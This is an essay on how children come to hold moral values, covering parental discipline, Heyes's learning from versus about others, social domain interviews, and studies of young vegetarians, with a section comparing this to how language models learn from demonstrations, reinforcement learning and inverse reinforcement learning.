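# How children come to hold moral values of their own, and what this suggests about aligning AI by imitation

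## What it means to adopt, learn or be taught a value

Moral development is how children come to tell right from wrong and to act on the difference. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much of it adults hand down and how much children work out for themselves. The question now also interests researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on the values people intend, because developers train those systems partly on examples of human behaviour. Grusec (2019), in *How Values Are Learned*, defines values as beliefs that carry emotion and motivate behaviour. By that definition, a child who can recite a rule but does not care about it does not yet hold the value.

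In a May 2013 video from Brazil, a three-year-old named Luiz Antonio explained to his mother why he did not want to eat his octopus gnocchi. He said that animals die when we eat them, that he likes them on their feet and happy, and that people ought to look after them (Global Voices, *Brazilian Toddler's Vegetarian Wisdom Goes Viral*, 2013). His mother, in tears, asked him to eat just the rice and potatoes. Other children have objected to meat for similar reasons. *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat* (Hussar and Harris, 2009) reports interviews with 16 children aged 6 to 10 who had given up meat in meat-eating families, all of whom cited the death or suffering of animals.

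Children like these make two claims attractive. One is that children do not simply adopt the values of the adults who raise them. The other is that moral competence, the ability to recognise what matters morally in a new situation, judge it and act accordingly, needs little direct teaching. Either claim could be true without the other, though people often treat them as one. A child might copy her parents' values without ever being given a lesson, much as she picks up their accent. Or she might sit through years of lessons, understand them and reject her parents' values, though she may have learned from those lessons the vocabulary she uses to reject them.

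We can learn mainly about adoption from the young vegetarians. We can learn much less about teaching, because other people had told them about how farms raise and slaughter animals. In conversation after the interviews, they said they had never seen this themselves and knew of it from talking with others, particularly other children.

A child who refuses to eat the octopus his parents serve may still be acting on a value he adopted from them. They may well have taught him as a toddler to be gentle with the dog, and if he extends that lesson to the octopus, he is applying a family value more widely than his parents do. Moral autonomy means judging and acting on moral reasons that one accepts oneself, even where parents differ. Those reasons need not be original. Resemblance between parent and child also doesn't prove that the parent transmitted a value. Transmission means that the child holds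 a value because the parent holds it, and relatives can also resemble each other because they share genes or a neighbourhood.

### Five routes

Explicit instruction means telling a learner in words what is right or wrong, and it can take the form of a command or an explanation. Suppose a four-year-old girl snatches a boy's toy and he starts to cry. Her father might command her to give it back, or he might explain that the boy is crying because she took his toy. The command settles what to do about this toy, but the explanation draws her attention to another child's distress, which she can look for in later situations that may not involve a toy.

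She can also learn without anyone explaining the value to her. An older brother who hands over his toys when someone asks is modelling a behaviour she can copy, though she has to work out which part of it to copy. Praise for returning the toy is a reward, and losing it for an afternoon is a punishment. She may also see the tears, remember losing a toy of her own and infer from that experience, with no adult in the room, that snatching is a rotten thing to do. Her own conduct can also shape her values. Grusec describes a six-month study of 10- to 12-year-olds by Vecchione and colleagues in which behaviour predicted later changes in values somewhat better than values predicted later changes in behaviour. The children seem to have adjusted what they believed to what they had been doing.

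Families mix these routes, and Grusec's scheme doesn't separate all of them. She sorts upbringing into five kinds of situation, which she calls "domains". In the control domain, parents correct misbehaviour with reward and punishment combined with reasoning. Guided learning is teaching at the child's level of understanding, and group participation is watching others and joining in. The last two, protection (comforting a distressed child) and reciprocity (going along with a child's reasonable requests), build the relationship that supports teaching in the first three.

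Grusec's scheme groups scolding with explaining, which makes sense for a book about parenting because a mother who scolds usually explains as well. But the grouping makes it hard to tell whether the scolding or the explanation caused any improvement in the child's behavior. The scheme also has no separate place for the inferences a child makes alone, because its domains classify interactions between parent and child. Yet Grusec holds that children construct their values and do not just receive them.

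### Perception and acceptance

Much research on discipline compared techniques, typically contrasting reasoning with "power assertion", the use of threats, force and penalties. Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, shifted attention to how the child responds to the parent's message. On their account, a child adopts a value through discipline in two steps, either of which can fail. She first perceives the message accurately and then accepts it.

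A father may tell his daughter to finish her plate because he thinks it is wrong to waste food. She may take him to mean that wasting food is wrong, or that fathers should be obeyed. If she accepts the second message, she acquires a value he was not trying to teach. If she understands the first, she may still disagree with it. If, to use invented numbers, 70 per cent of children understand the message and 70 per cent of those accept it, only 49 per cent acquire the father's value this way. Of every 100 children, 30 misunderstand him and 21 understand him but reject the value, so most of the children who don't acquire it misunderstood him rather than rejected it.

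Grusec and Goodnow name three things that promote acceptance: the child sees the parent's action as appropriate, she is motivated to accept the parent's position, and she perceives the value as one she generated herself. Because of the third, people's own accounts of where their values came from are weak evidence. A woman who sincerely reports that she always hated waste, and that nobody taught her to, may have learned this from her parents so successfully that it feels like her own idea. The model also allows for goals other than acceptance, such as the child moving beyond the parent's position, so a child who departs from her parents need not count as a failure of upbringing.

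Researchers have separately measured how accurately children perceive their parents' values and whether they accept them. In *Parenting and Adolescents' Accuracy in Perceiving Parental Values*, Knafo and Schwartz (2003) asked 547 Israeli adolescents aged 16 to 18 what values their parents wanted them to hold, and asked the parents too. Adolescents perceived their parents' values more accurately when the parents agreed with each other and when the adolescents saw them as warm and responsive. In *Relational identification with parents, parenting, and parent-child value similarity among adolescents*, they found that adolescents who identified more with their parents were more likely to accept the values they perceived in them.

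However, children may read their own values into their parents. Stattin's *Both parents and adolescents project their own values* reports that, in 518 parent-adolescent pairs, each side largely projected its own values onto the other and perceived the other's values with low accuracy. A girl who cares about the environment and assumes that her mother does too will look in a survey as if she had accepted her mother's value.

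Whether a parent's action seems appropriate to a child appears to depend partly on the parent's own conduct. Assor and Cohen (2025), in *Parents' value demonstration as a determinant of youth experiences*, asked 105 Israeli adolescents, just under 15 on average, which of 29 problem behaviours they had engaged in during the past month and how their parents had reacted to the most serious one. Adolescents who thought their parents failed to live by their own values were more likely to find warnings frustrating and to respond with defiance. So a parent's example may matter both as something to copy and as a condition for children to take the parent's words seriously. However, the same teenagers rated both their parents' conduct and their own defiance, and defiant teenagers may be quicker to call their parents hypocrites.

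How early the model applies is debatable. Robichaud and Mageau (2020) extend it to children of all ages, arguing that those who find a parent's intervention acceptable are more likely to take on the value behind it. Kochanska (1994), in *Beyond Cognition*, a commentary on the original article, thought the model best suited to middle childhood and adolescence. For the first three years, she looked instead to emotional reactions to wrongdoing, early self-control, temperament, and "social referencing", a small child's habit of checking an adult's reaction to see how to interpret something. Kochanska's restriction seems sensible for very young children, because a child of eighteen months may be upset at having broken something well before she can judge whether her mother's reaction was fair.

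### Learning from people and learning about them

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes draws a different distinction, which can apply within any of the five routes, based on whether the person the child learns from needs to have the competence the child acquires. In *Is Morality a Gadget?* (Heyes, 2019), a child learns *from* others when what the child learns resembles, and causally depends on, what the other person knows. A child who learns *about* others uses their observable features as material for learning, without acquiring a competence from them.

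One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether a child would still learn a skill if the people around them lacked it. Children learn to recognise faces by their overall arrangement, and they do it by seeing faces. The faces of people who had lost that ability through brain injury would serve just as well, because the child is learning about faces. To learn to read aloud, however, a child must hear the right sounds while looking at the print, and only someone who can read will reliably supply them. Many skills combine both kinds of learning. Heyes, for example, learned the finger movements for making pastry from her mother and the exact proportions by trial and error on her own.

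Heyes's moral example is the Hindu custom of bowing to elders. If adults tell a child to bow and explain that it shows respect, he learns from them. He might instead watch people bow, guess that one bows to anybody bigger, see a man bow to somebody smaller, and revise the guess until he arrives at respect for authority. This is mostly learning about people, since it would work even if the adults were bowing out of habit. He might also try a bow and watch the faces around him. If people look pleased or annoyed because they themselves hold the norm, he is again learning from them, although nobody intends to teach him. Heyes calls this "leaking".

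Parents can also convey attitudes through what they say without meaning to. She cites work by Chalik and Rhodes in which parents talked through a picture book with their children. The parents were equally likely to say that members of the child's own group and of another group deserved help, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why to help the child's own group, probably without noticing.

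An observer who counted moral lessons at home and found very few would learn that this channel is narrow, but not how much of the child's morality came from adults. A child could inherit nearly all of it through adults' winces, smiles and choices of words. Heyes does not assert that children do, and reports that she looked for an answer in the research literature and found none. She blames mainly a bias towards innate explanations and the habit of conflating the two kinds of learning, and adds that researchers should take more interest in what children meet in everyday life.

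Researchers also disagree about what children learn from reward and punishment. Ho and colleagues, whom Heyes discusses, imagine a father who rewards his daughter for sharing toys and punishes her for hoarding them. They argue that if she treated his reactions only as incentives, she would stop sharing once he was gone, so children must read such reactions as messages about what is right. Heyes replies that rats and pigeons often keep doing what once earned a reward long after the rewards end, especially if the rewards came only now and then. The playmates' delight can also become rewarding in itself. But she grants that a habit of sharing toys is not yet a general norm of sharing. This is a large concession, because moral competence concerns new situations.

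### Durkheim and Piaget

An older version of the argument sets the French sociologist Émile Durkheim against the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In lectures on moral education in Paris at the start of the twentieth century, Durkheim held that a society's morality exists before the child and comes to him from outside with authority, and that the schoolteacher speaks for it. He thought the child needs discipline and attachment to a group. He also wanted autonomy, by which he meant consenting to the rules through understanding the reasons for them.

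For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget watched Swiss boys play marbles. The younger boys treated the rules as sacred and fixed by their elders, while those around ten thought players could change a rule if everyone agreed. He concluded that respect for adults produces obedience, and that a sense of justice grows mainly out of dealings between equals.

Anderson (2006), in *Why Do Young Children Choose to Become Vegetarians?*, presents the young vegetarians as evidence against Piaget, on the ground that he thought children of this age incapable of independent moral decisions. Yet Paul Harris, who supervised the research, told Anderson that the children were "being influenced by other children" against the practice of their own homes. Their choices count against Piaget's timetable for moral development but fit his view that peers contribute to it.

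### How a language model acquires its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next "token", a word or a piece of one. It is first trained to predict human writing. At each point in an enormous body of text, an algorithm changes the settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The goal is to minimize the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.69 when p is 50 per cent and 4.6 when p is 1 per cent. The text includes sermons, advice columns, court judgments and many quarrels, so the model absorbs a lot of moral talk that nobody wrote to teach it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik begins her comparison of AI with children from this dependence on what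 people have already written.

A model trained only this way will continue a cruel text as readily as a kind one. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. This data often consists of demonstrations, which are requests paired with good replies written by people or by another model. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text is now an example of the behaviour the developer wants. Training an AI system to reproduce the behaviour in a set of demonstrations is called imitation learning. The same method can train a robot arm from recordings of a human operator. Its familiar weakness is that the demonstrations cover only some situations, so a small error can take the system into one where it has nothing to imitate.

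In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards answers that score higher. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. For manners and morals, it often comes from a second model, which either has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers or judges answers against a constitution, the developer's written account of the values it wants the model being trained to have. This resembles reward and punishment in childhood, and it raises the same question of whether the learner acquires a value or only a habit that earns rewards.

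In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes behaviour, infers the goals or rewards that would explain it, and then acts on those goals. For example, a household robot might watch a man vacuum in a wide arc around a sleeping cat. A robot that imitated him would learn to follow the same arc, but one that inferred his goal might conclude that he does not want to wake the cat, and so also avoid slamming the door, even though he never demonstrated this.

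The inference is uncertain because many goals fit the same behaviour. The man may, for example, be afraid of cats. The method is to find a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores at least as well as every alternative. A function that gives zero to everything passes that test because all behaviours score the same, so researchers have to add assumptions, for instance about how often people fail to do what they want.

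In Grusec and Goodnow's terms, inverse reinforcement learning is a method of perception. The designers build in acceptance by making the system pursue whatever goals it infers. If it were installed in Luiz Antonio's kitchen, it might well conclude that the family likes octopus and cook it.

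## Interviews: how children judge rules, authorities and their parents' practices

Piaget watched boys argue about marbles, a game in which breaking a rule does little harm. From the mid-1970s, the American psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children about hitting and stealing as well as games and manners, and found that children judged these kinds of rule differently. Their social domain theory holds that young children already separate moral rules, which forbid harm or unfairness, from conventional rules, which hold only because a group or an authority set them. The theory adds a personal domain, covering matters such as one's choice of friends, which people judge to be outside adults' legitimate authority (Smetana, 2014). If the theory is right, children don't see adults as the source of every rule, even when adults set nearly all the rules they live under.

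### How the interview works

The interviewer starts with a short story, often shown on a picture card. For example, a girl called Susan pushes a classmate out of the way to be first in line. The child rates what Susan did as "OK", "a little bad" or "very bad". The interviewer then asks whether pushing would be all right if Susan's school had no rules, or if the teacher said it was fine. Some interviewers also ask about children in another country, as BOLD's *Young children don't blindly adopt adult norms* describes. After the child gives a reason, the interviewer asks the same questions about a breach of convention, such as eating salad with one's fingers.

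We would learn little from the rating alone, because a child may call pushing "very bad" just because adults get angry about it. We learn more by asking whether pushing would be wrong if there were no rule against it. A child who objects only because the teacher forbids pushing should stop objecting once the teacher allows it.

Preschoolers mostly judge harmful acts to be wrong even when no rule forbids them. *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* (Hardecker, 2016) summarises an early study by Smetana (1981), in which children of three or four judged harmful acts to be more serious than mere rule-breaking, more deserving of punishment, and less dependent on there being a rule. Even critics of the theory accept that this pattern is widespread. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) reports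 that researchers have found much the same answers from the age of three and a half upwards, across a substantial range of nationalities and religions.

Young children also justify their judgments differently for the two kinds of rule. In the experiment reported in *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments*, preschoolers cited the rule about boxes to justify punishing someone who had put a toy in the wrong box. When someone had stolen, they mostly just said "He stole", presumably because they thought the child they were talking to already knew that stealing was wrong.

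We can't tell from these answers how the children came to object to stealing. A child can learn from an authority that an act is wrong whatever authorities say. For example, a boy who tells an interviewer that hitting is wrong even when the teacher allows it may have learned this from his mother, who has told him many times that he must not hit people, whatever anyone else says.

Smetana partly addressed this problem in 1985 by using acts that no adult could have mentioned to the children. Denis Tatone describes the experiment in Cognition and Culture's *Meat-eating in the eyes of young vegetarians*. Preschoolers heard stories in which one child did something with a made-up name, such as "mibbing" or "fepping", and another child was upset afterwards. They judged the acts wrong and gave the distress as their reason, even when they knew of it only because a teacher mentioned it. So the children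 could judge a new act from what they knew of its effects. They may still have learned from adults the general principle that upsetting people is wrong. Mothers also respond differently to moral and conventional breaches, so children could learn part of the distinction from those responses.

### Orders from adults

In the basic interview, the adult only permits something. In a harder test, the adult in the story gives an order, and researchers vary who gives it. Laupa (1995), in *Children's Reasoning About Authority in Home and School Contexts*, had 35 boys and 35 girls in grades 1 to 6 evaluate people of different ages and family positions who either settled a dispute about turns or enforced a convention. In *Mothers' and Teachers' Home and School Rules*, Tisak, Crane-Ross and colleagues described a mother who permitted an act and a teacher who forbade it, or the reverse, and asked children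 which of them the child in the story should obey.

Korean children judged orders by their content as well as by who gave them, though one might expect deference to be strongest in a culture that asks for it. Kim (2001), in *Korean Children's Concepts of Adult and Peer Authority*, interviewed 48 children from the first, third and fifth grades about a fight and a dispute over the rules of a game. The children accepted an order to stop fighting from adults and peers in authority, and also from an adult with no position of authority. They rejected orders that failed to prevent harm, even from an adult in authority. In the dispute over the game, they cared most about whether the person giving the order knew the rules.

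These children seem to have considered what an order would do and whether the person was competent to give it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that young children think whatever an adult says is right. They could still have learned from adults that fighting is bad, because a child who has learned that rule from many adults has good reason to reject a strange order from one of them.

Adult status matters a good deal when a rule is conventional. Nobes and Pawson (2003), in *Children's Understanding of Social Rules and Social Status*, found that children thought conventions invented by adults were harder to change than those invented by children. They judged it almost as illegitimate for a child to alter an adult's convention as to alter a moral rule. Piaget may have seen some of this effect, because the younger marble players believed that their rules came from their elders. So the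 boundary between morality and convention looks less sharp when a child in the story tries to change the rule.

### The independent vegetarians

Hitting is a poor example for telling children's moral views apart from their parents', because the parents disapprove of it too. Hussar and Harris looked for a case in which the child and the household disagree. Their first study compared the 16 young vegetarians from meat-eating families, whom they called "independent vegetarians", with two other groups of 16 children of similar age: "family vegetarians", whose parents were also vegetarian, and meat eaters from meat-eating families. In a chat about food, each child named a kind of meat they did not eat, and the interviewer asked why.

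| Reason given | Independent vegetarians | Family vegetarians | Meat eaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Religion | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Family practice | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Taste | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Health | 1 | 1 | 5 |

(Some children gave more than one reason.)

The family vegetarians had adopted their parents' practice, but fewer than half of them gave the death or suffering of animals as their reason. One reply that the researchers classed as family practice was "If my parents weren't vegetarian, I wouldn't be vegetarian either". Children can evidently adopt a practice from their parents without having a moral reason for it, although some of these parents may have had religious or other reasons of their own.

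The independent group's unanimity deserves a little less weight because of how the children were selected. A child who stops eating what everyone else at the table eats must have some motive, so recruiting only such children selects for strong motives. It is still striking that all 16 had the same motive, when it could have been disgust or health.

The same children then judged 12 story cards: three moral breaches, three conventional breaches, three personal choices, and three acts of eating meat. Vegetarians of both kinds rated eating meat as acceptable, as did the meat eaters. They found it about as acceptable as colouring a drawing with a purple crayon. The pattern was the same when the children imagined a school with no rules. So children who refused meat because animals suffer for it did not think it was wrong for Susan, a character in one of the stories, to eat a roast beef sandwich.

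Hussar and Harris considered whether the independent vegetarians were tolerant because they didn't want to condemn their own parents. They thought this unlikely, because the family vegetarians, who had no meat-eating parents to protect, were just as tolerant. That argument isn't conclusive, since the two groups could be tolerant for different reasons. Hussar and Harris preferred the explanation that children see giving up meat as a commitment that binds only those who have made it, and they tested this in a second study.

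That study had 55 children: 17 independent vegetarians, 19 family vegetarians and 19 meat eaters. Eight in each group had also been in the first study. Each child judged four people eating each of five kinds of meat. One had promised for moral reasons not to eat meat, another had promised for personal reasons, a third had made no such promise, and the fourth was the child being interviewed. All three groups thought it "very bad" for the morally committed person to eat meat, "bad" for the personally committed one, and "OK" for the person who had promised nothing. But both groups of vegetarians said it would be "very bad" if they themselves ate meat, while the meat eaters said it would be fine if they did.

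The result fits the commitment explanation, but children also consider it wrong to break a promise, so they may have been condemning the broken promise more than the harm to the animal. They judged the moral vegetarian more harshly, which suggests that the reason for the promise mattered too. On Cognition and Culture, Tatone objects that the children were told explicitly that the uncommitted person had never promised to avoid meat, so they may have pictured someone who had considered it and decided against it. A reader, Guillaume Dezecache, suggested that the children might have judged the uncommitted person by society's standards instead of their own.

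Tatone also reports that Harris later suggested the children may be tolerant because they regard vegetarianism as more than duty requires, and that being a small minority may also matter. We condemn a liar whether or not he has promised to tell the truth, but we hardly ever meet people who openly reject honesty, whereas a vegetarian child meets people every day who have never thought of giving up meat. If Harris is right about the minority, what people around these children do affects whom they condemn, but not what they think is wrong. Tatone wonders whether the tolerance would turn into condemnation if most people became vegetarian.

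The interviews are good evidence of moral autonomy in one respect, because the children gave moral reasons for departing from a practice they saw their parents follow daily, and they held themselves to those reasons. The evidence is weak in other respects, partly because the groups were small, mostly white and middle-class, and came from the suburbs of one or two cities in the north-eastern United States. The researchers also found the vegetarians by snowball sampling, in which participants lead the researcher to others, such as their friends. These children had heard about farming and slaughter mainly from other children, so the 16 vegetarians may represent far fewer than 16 separate decisions.

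No one recorded how the decisions began, either. A playmate might have told a child how a pig dies, and she might then have concluded that eating pork is wrong. Like Smetana's preschoolers with mibbing, she would have taken a fact on trust and made the moral judgment herself. Or the playmate might have told her that eating pork is wrong, in which case she would have adopted a value from a peer. She would give the interviewer the same answer either way, that she doesn't like the idea of killing animals.

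### Children, adults and the worth of animals

Hussar and Harris expected that vegetarian children might also hold unusual views about cruelty to animals. In a later study, *Vegetarian and Nonvegetarian Children's Judgments of Harm to Animals and Humans*, they showed 60 children aged 7 to 12, again in three equal groups, pictures of someone kicking, pulling or throwing a rock at an animal or a person. The vegetarians' judgements did not differ from the others'. All three groups judged attacks on animals to be worse than the same attacks on a brother, sister or classmate. They judged attacks on pets to be the worst, followed by attacks on wild animals and then farm animals.

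The children did not necessarily value animals above people. When they explained why an attack on an animal was worse, 38 per cent of their explanations mentioned how vulnerable the animal was and 20 per cent that it had done nothing to provoke the attack. Hussar and Harris also cite work by Fonseca and colleagues in which fourth graders wanted people to treat animals humanely but placed a higher value on human life. The meat eaters' answers do show that they already had the concern that the independent vegetarians acted on, though they had not applied it to what they ate.

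Other researchers have asked children directly to weigh human lives against animal lives. *Early Attempts to Stop Eating Meat* (McGuire, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and cites the finding that children in the United States, Spain and Poland valued animal and human lives equally in moral dilemmas (Wilks and colleagues, 2021; Caviola and colleagues, 2025; Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2025). The title of the Wilks paper, *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, is more cautious. Children also relied less than adults on an animal's intelligence, or on whether people eat it, when deciding how much it matters. In McGuire's earlier studies, British children thought it less acceptable to eat animals than adults did, and gave animal welfare as a reason.

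That last finding is compatible with the American meat eaters' rating of a roast beef sandwich as "OK". Hussar and Harris compared children with other children, on a three-point scale, and a group that mostly finds meat acceptable can still find it less acceptable than adults do.

These differences are evidence against simple copying, because the children had grown up among adults who rank humans far above animals and had not yet adopted that ranking. Most of them presumably will. If they do, the same evidence would illustrate acculturation, the process by which people take on the outlook of the society around them, and would mean that children's early departures from adult values are often temporary. The influence need not come from parents in particular, since friends, schools and supermarkets all treat cows as food.

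The gap has other possible explanations. McGuire and colleagues mention a theory by Piazza and colleagues that children judge meat eating harshly partly because they know little about how meat is produced. On that account, children may apply a moral view to living animals without noticing that it bears on their food, and have to reconcile that view with what they eat as they grow up. Adults who give weight to intelligence may also have thought of a reason that hadn't occurred to them at seven, in which case they changed their minds because of that reason rather than to conform.

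It is also unclear how much each person's views change with age. Comparing today's children with today's adults cannot separate the effect of growing older from that of being born later. In a 2024 YouGov survey that McGuire and colleagues cite, 17 per cent of British people aged 18 to 24 said they were vegetarian or vegan, against 8 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. Some of today's children may keep their views as adults. Researchers would have to follow the same children into adulthood to find out.

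### Does the moral-conventional distinction hold?

Social domain theory has trouble explaining the tolerant vegetarians. According to the theory, people apply moral rules to everyone, but these children applied theirs only to themselves and to those who had made a promise. Hussar and Harris proposed enlarging the moral domain to include acts that are wrong only for the person who has made a moral commitment, but other critics think the theory has a more fundamental problem.

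Domain theorists predict that people will judge an act that harms someone or violates their rights to be serious, wrong everywhere and wrong whatever an authority says, and will cite the harm. They predict that people will treat other acts as matters of convention. Kelly and colleagues collect several studies that contradict the second prediction. Nisan found that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave most of the "moral" answers about mixed-sex bathing and about calling a teacher by his first name. Nucci and Turiel, who are domain theorists, found that Orthodox Jewish children in the United States thought some religious rules were independent of authority, although breaking them hurt nobody. Nichols got similar answers from American children about disgusting table manners.

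A child is unlikely to work out alone, from the distress of victims, that it is wrong to use a teacher's first name. The village children must have learned this from their community, and they gave the rule the kind of force that American children reserve for the rule against hitting. So an answer of "still wrong, even if the teacher allows it" doesn't by itself show that the child reached the judgement without instruction.

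Kelly and colleagues then tested the first half of the prediction, that people reliably give the moral answers about harmful acts. They suspected that earlier studies had supported it only because all the examples came from the schoolyard. One researcher had used such examples even when interviewing imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adults online and showed each one a single scenario in two versions. In six of the scenarios, an authority allowed the harmful act in one version and prohibited it in the other.

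| Harmful act | Said it was OK when allowed | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in military training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abuse of prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Other scenarios varied the time and place. Many more people accepted an officer whipping a drunken sailor when the scenario was set three hundred years ago than when it was set in 2004. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which 11 per cent accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 per cent accepted in the American South.

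Domain theorists have a possible reply, because they had long recognised that people class some acts differently depending on what they believe about the facts. Hussar and Harris list corporal punishment among these acts and describe interviews by Wainryb, in which people who believed that children learn from a spanking tended to treat it as a personal choice. Someone who approves of spanking when the principal allows it may think that it does the child good, and may object to a forbidden spanking because the teacher is defying her principal. Permission can also change what an act is. A recruit who joins a programme that officially includes mock interrogations has arguably agreed to rough treatment, unlike a recruit whose sergeant abuses him against orders.

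This reply explains the barracks case better than the schoolyard case. Hitting is the theory's standard example of a moral breach, yet acceptance of it rose from 14 to 52 per cent when it was permitted. The reply also weakens the theory, because if people's factual beliefs decide which acts count as harmful in the relevant sense, a domain theorist can no longer predict their answers from the presence of a victim.

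The figures are less damaging than the size of the shifts suggests. In four of the six scenarios, most people still said the act was not OK when an authority allowed it. All the participants were also adults, and their answers about commandos don't undermine the finding that preschoolers object to pushing in a school without rules. The case for early moral judgement needs only that narrower finding. The adults' answers do cast doubt on the stronger claim that anyone who understands that an act causes harm will therefore judge it wrong regardless of authority. If that claim were true, moral competence would be easier to explain, because a child could carry the same reaction into any new situation.

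### Judgement and conduct

A child may tell a friendly adult that she would reject a teacher's order to keep fighting without ever having had to reject one. The stories are hypothetical, the right answer is often easy to guess, and children face no consequences for giving it and then behaving differently. Child & Family Blog's *Moral development in children and its links to reduced aggression* describes a study that compared young children's reactions to such stories with their behaviour. The researchers did not find correlations between these reactions and relational aggression (hurting others through their friendships), but thought they might emerge at a later age.

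The young vegetarians are a partial exception, since they had apparently changed what they ate as well as what they said. But Hussar and Harris interviewed them only once, and the sample didn't include children who had tried to give up meat and failed. McGuire and colleagues give some idea of how many such children there may be. They asked 1,063 people in the UK aged 18 to 26 whether, while growing up, they had ever considered giving up meat. Nearly half had (516), and about half of those had actually stopped eating it (258), some for a few days and others permanently.

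The researchers then questioned 461 young adults who had thought of giving up meat. They had first thought of it at eleven and a half on average, and those who gave it up did so at about thirteen. Of the 181 who had given it up and answered the question, 162 had since gone back to eating meat. The relapse rate is uncertain, however, because 68 of 258 people in the shorter first survey said they had stopped permanently. The common reasons for going back were taste, health, social influence and convenience. Hardly anyone seems to have been persuaded by an argument, though a few said that one person giving up meat made no difference.

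Parental support was the strongest predictor of whether the young people had managed to stop eating meat when they wanted to. They remembered their parents as two and a half points more supportive, on a seven-point scale, of the return to meat than of the attempt to give it up. These memories may be biased, since people who went back to meat may find it comforting to recall that their families made giving it up difficult. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a ten-year-old can decide alone that it is wrong to eat pigs but usually depends on parents to buy the food.

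## Observation: how much moral teaching children receive at home and in other societies

Interviews with children can't show how often adults have told them that hitting is wrong, and parents' reports of their own teaching are unreliable. In *Teaching*, the anthropologist David Lancy retells a case from the Asabano of Papua New Guinea. The parents all told an ethnographer called Little that they showed their children how to do things step by step, but he had seen no teaching at all when he watched them. He attributed their answer to village pastors, who had been preaching that Christian parents have a duty to instruct their children.

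Other researchers have filmed children in homes and camps and counted how often adults give them moral teaching. The counts depend on what the researchers include as teaching. An adult may simply intervene, by saying "don't hit your brother" or lifting the child away. She may also give a reason, such as that the blow will hurt, or state a general principle, such as that we don't hit people. A child could easily hear ten commands an hour and a general principle once a week.

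### A toddler's hour

Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, studied 26 families in the western United States. An observer filmed each family at home for two and a half hours when the child was about 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months, for a total of 72 visits and 180 hours. The observer logged each time the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or criticised what the child had done.

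Mothers intervened 1,861 times, not counting a few rare kinds of intervention. Only 120 interventions, about 6 per cent, concerned harm to others, typically hitting, biting or kicking a parent, sibling or pet. The rest had nothing to do with morality. Of all interventions, 56 per cent concerned inconvenience, such as spilled food, and 38 per cent concerned danger to the child.

Mothers gave a reason in 41 per cent of all situations. When they gave one for stopping a child from hurting someone, they mentioned the harm to the victim in 63 per cent of cases and a general rule in 11 per cent. Dahl doesn't multiply these figures together, so the last three rows below are our own rough estimates. We applied the 41 per cent to harm because he found no significant difference between the kinds of situation in how often mothers gave reasons.

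| What the mother did | Times in 180 hours | Roughly once every |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened, for whatever cause | 1,861 | 6 minutes |
| Intervened over harm to others | 120 | 1½ hours |
| Intervened over harm and gave a reason | about 49 | 3½ to 4 hours |
| Intervened over harm and mentioned the harm to the victim | about 31 | 6 hours |
| Intervened over harm and stated a general rule | about 5 | 33 hours |

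Even one general rule against hurting people in 33 hours adds up over time, though some theorists argue that such input is too poor to explain what children come to know. In a year, a toddler who spent ten hours a day in such company would provoke about 2,400 interventions over harm. He would hear about the victim's pain some 600 times and a general rule about 110 times.

The true totals may well be higher, because the observers logged only what mothers did about this one child's behaviour. Every family also had an older child under eight at home, and the count leaves out what a toddler is taught by watching his sister get scolded for kicking. It also leaves out fathers' corrections, praise and bedtime stories. On the other hand, mothers may correct more than usual when they are being filmed, and these were mostly college-educated parents who had volunteered for research.

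At this age, how mothers speak may matter more than what they say. Dahl cites a finding that infants early in their second year understood only 30 to 40 per cent of requests for objects. Mothers were firmest about harm to others. In those cases, 90 per cent of their commands were direct, compared with 76 per cent when the child was in danger and 73 per cent when he was making a mess or being a nuisance. When a child became upset at being stopped, mothers comforted him or otherwise made it easier for him in 41 per cent of cases involving danger, but in only 8 per cent of cases involving harm to others. They compromised or gave in over harm only 2.5 per cent of the time.

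The dangers were on average more serious than the blows, so the physical stakes don't explain why mothers were firmer about the blows. A toddler who can't follow what his mother says could still notice that she will bargain about climbing on the couch but not about biting. If he does, he is learning something she may not know she is teaching, which Heyes calls "leaking".

The reasons mothers gave also differed by type of misdeed. They mentioned harm to other people almost exclusively when the child had hurt or was about to hurt someone. Dahl cites earlier studies in which mothers responded to harm by talking about other people's wellbeing, including Smetana's 1989 observations of toddlers at home, which compared moral breaches with conventional ones. In the homes Dahl studied, breaches of convention made up only about 2 per cent of what mothers reacted to, so children this young had far more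 occasion to compare hitting with making a mess than with bad manners.

### Talk between corrections

Families also talk about right and wrong when nobody is misbehaving. For *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008) searched for words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean" in transcripts of two children's talk at home between the ages of two and a half and five. They found 1,333 conversations about moral matters. The children tended to be active in these conversations and talked mainly about how other people behaved and what they were like. They used moral talk mostly to give or ask for reasons, to express feelings, and to approve or disapprove.

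A count of mothers' corrections misses reasons of this kind, because the child may ask for them. A three-year-old who asks why the wolf is mean may get an explanation that nobody had planned. But the two children differed substantially, and two are too few to show how much moral talk is normal. Bartsch (2020), in *Children's everyday moral conversation speaks to the emergence of obligation*, treats such differences between children as something theories of moral development should address.

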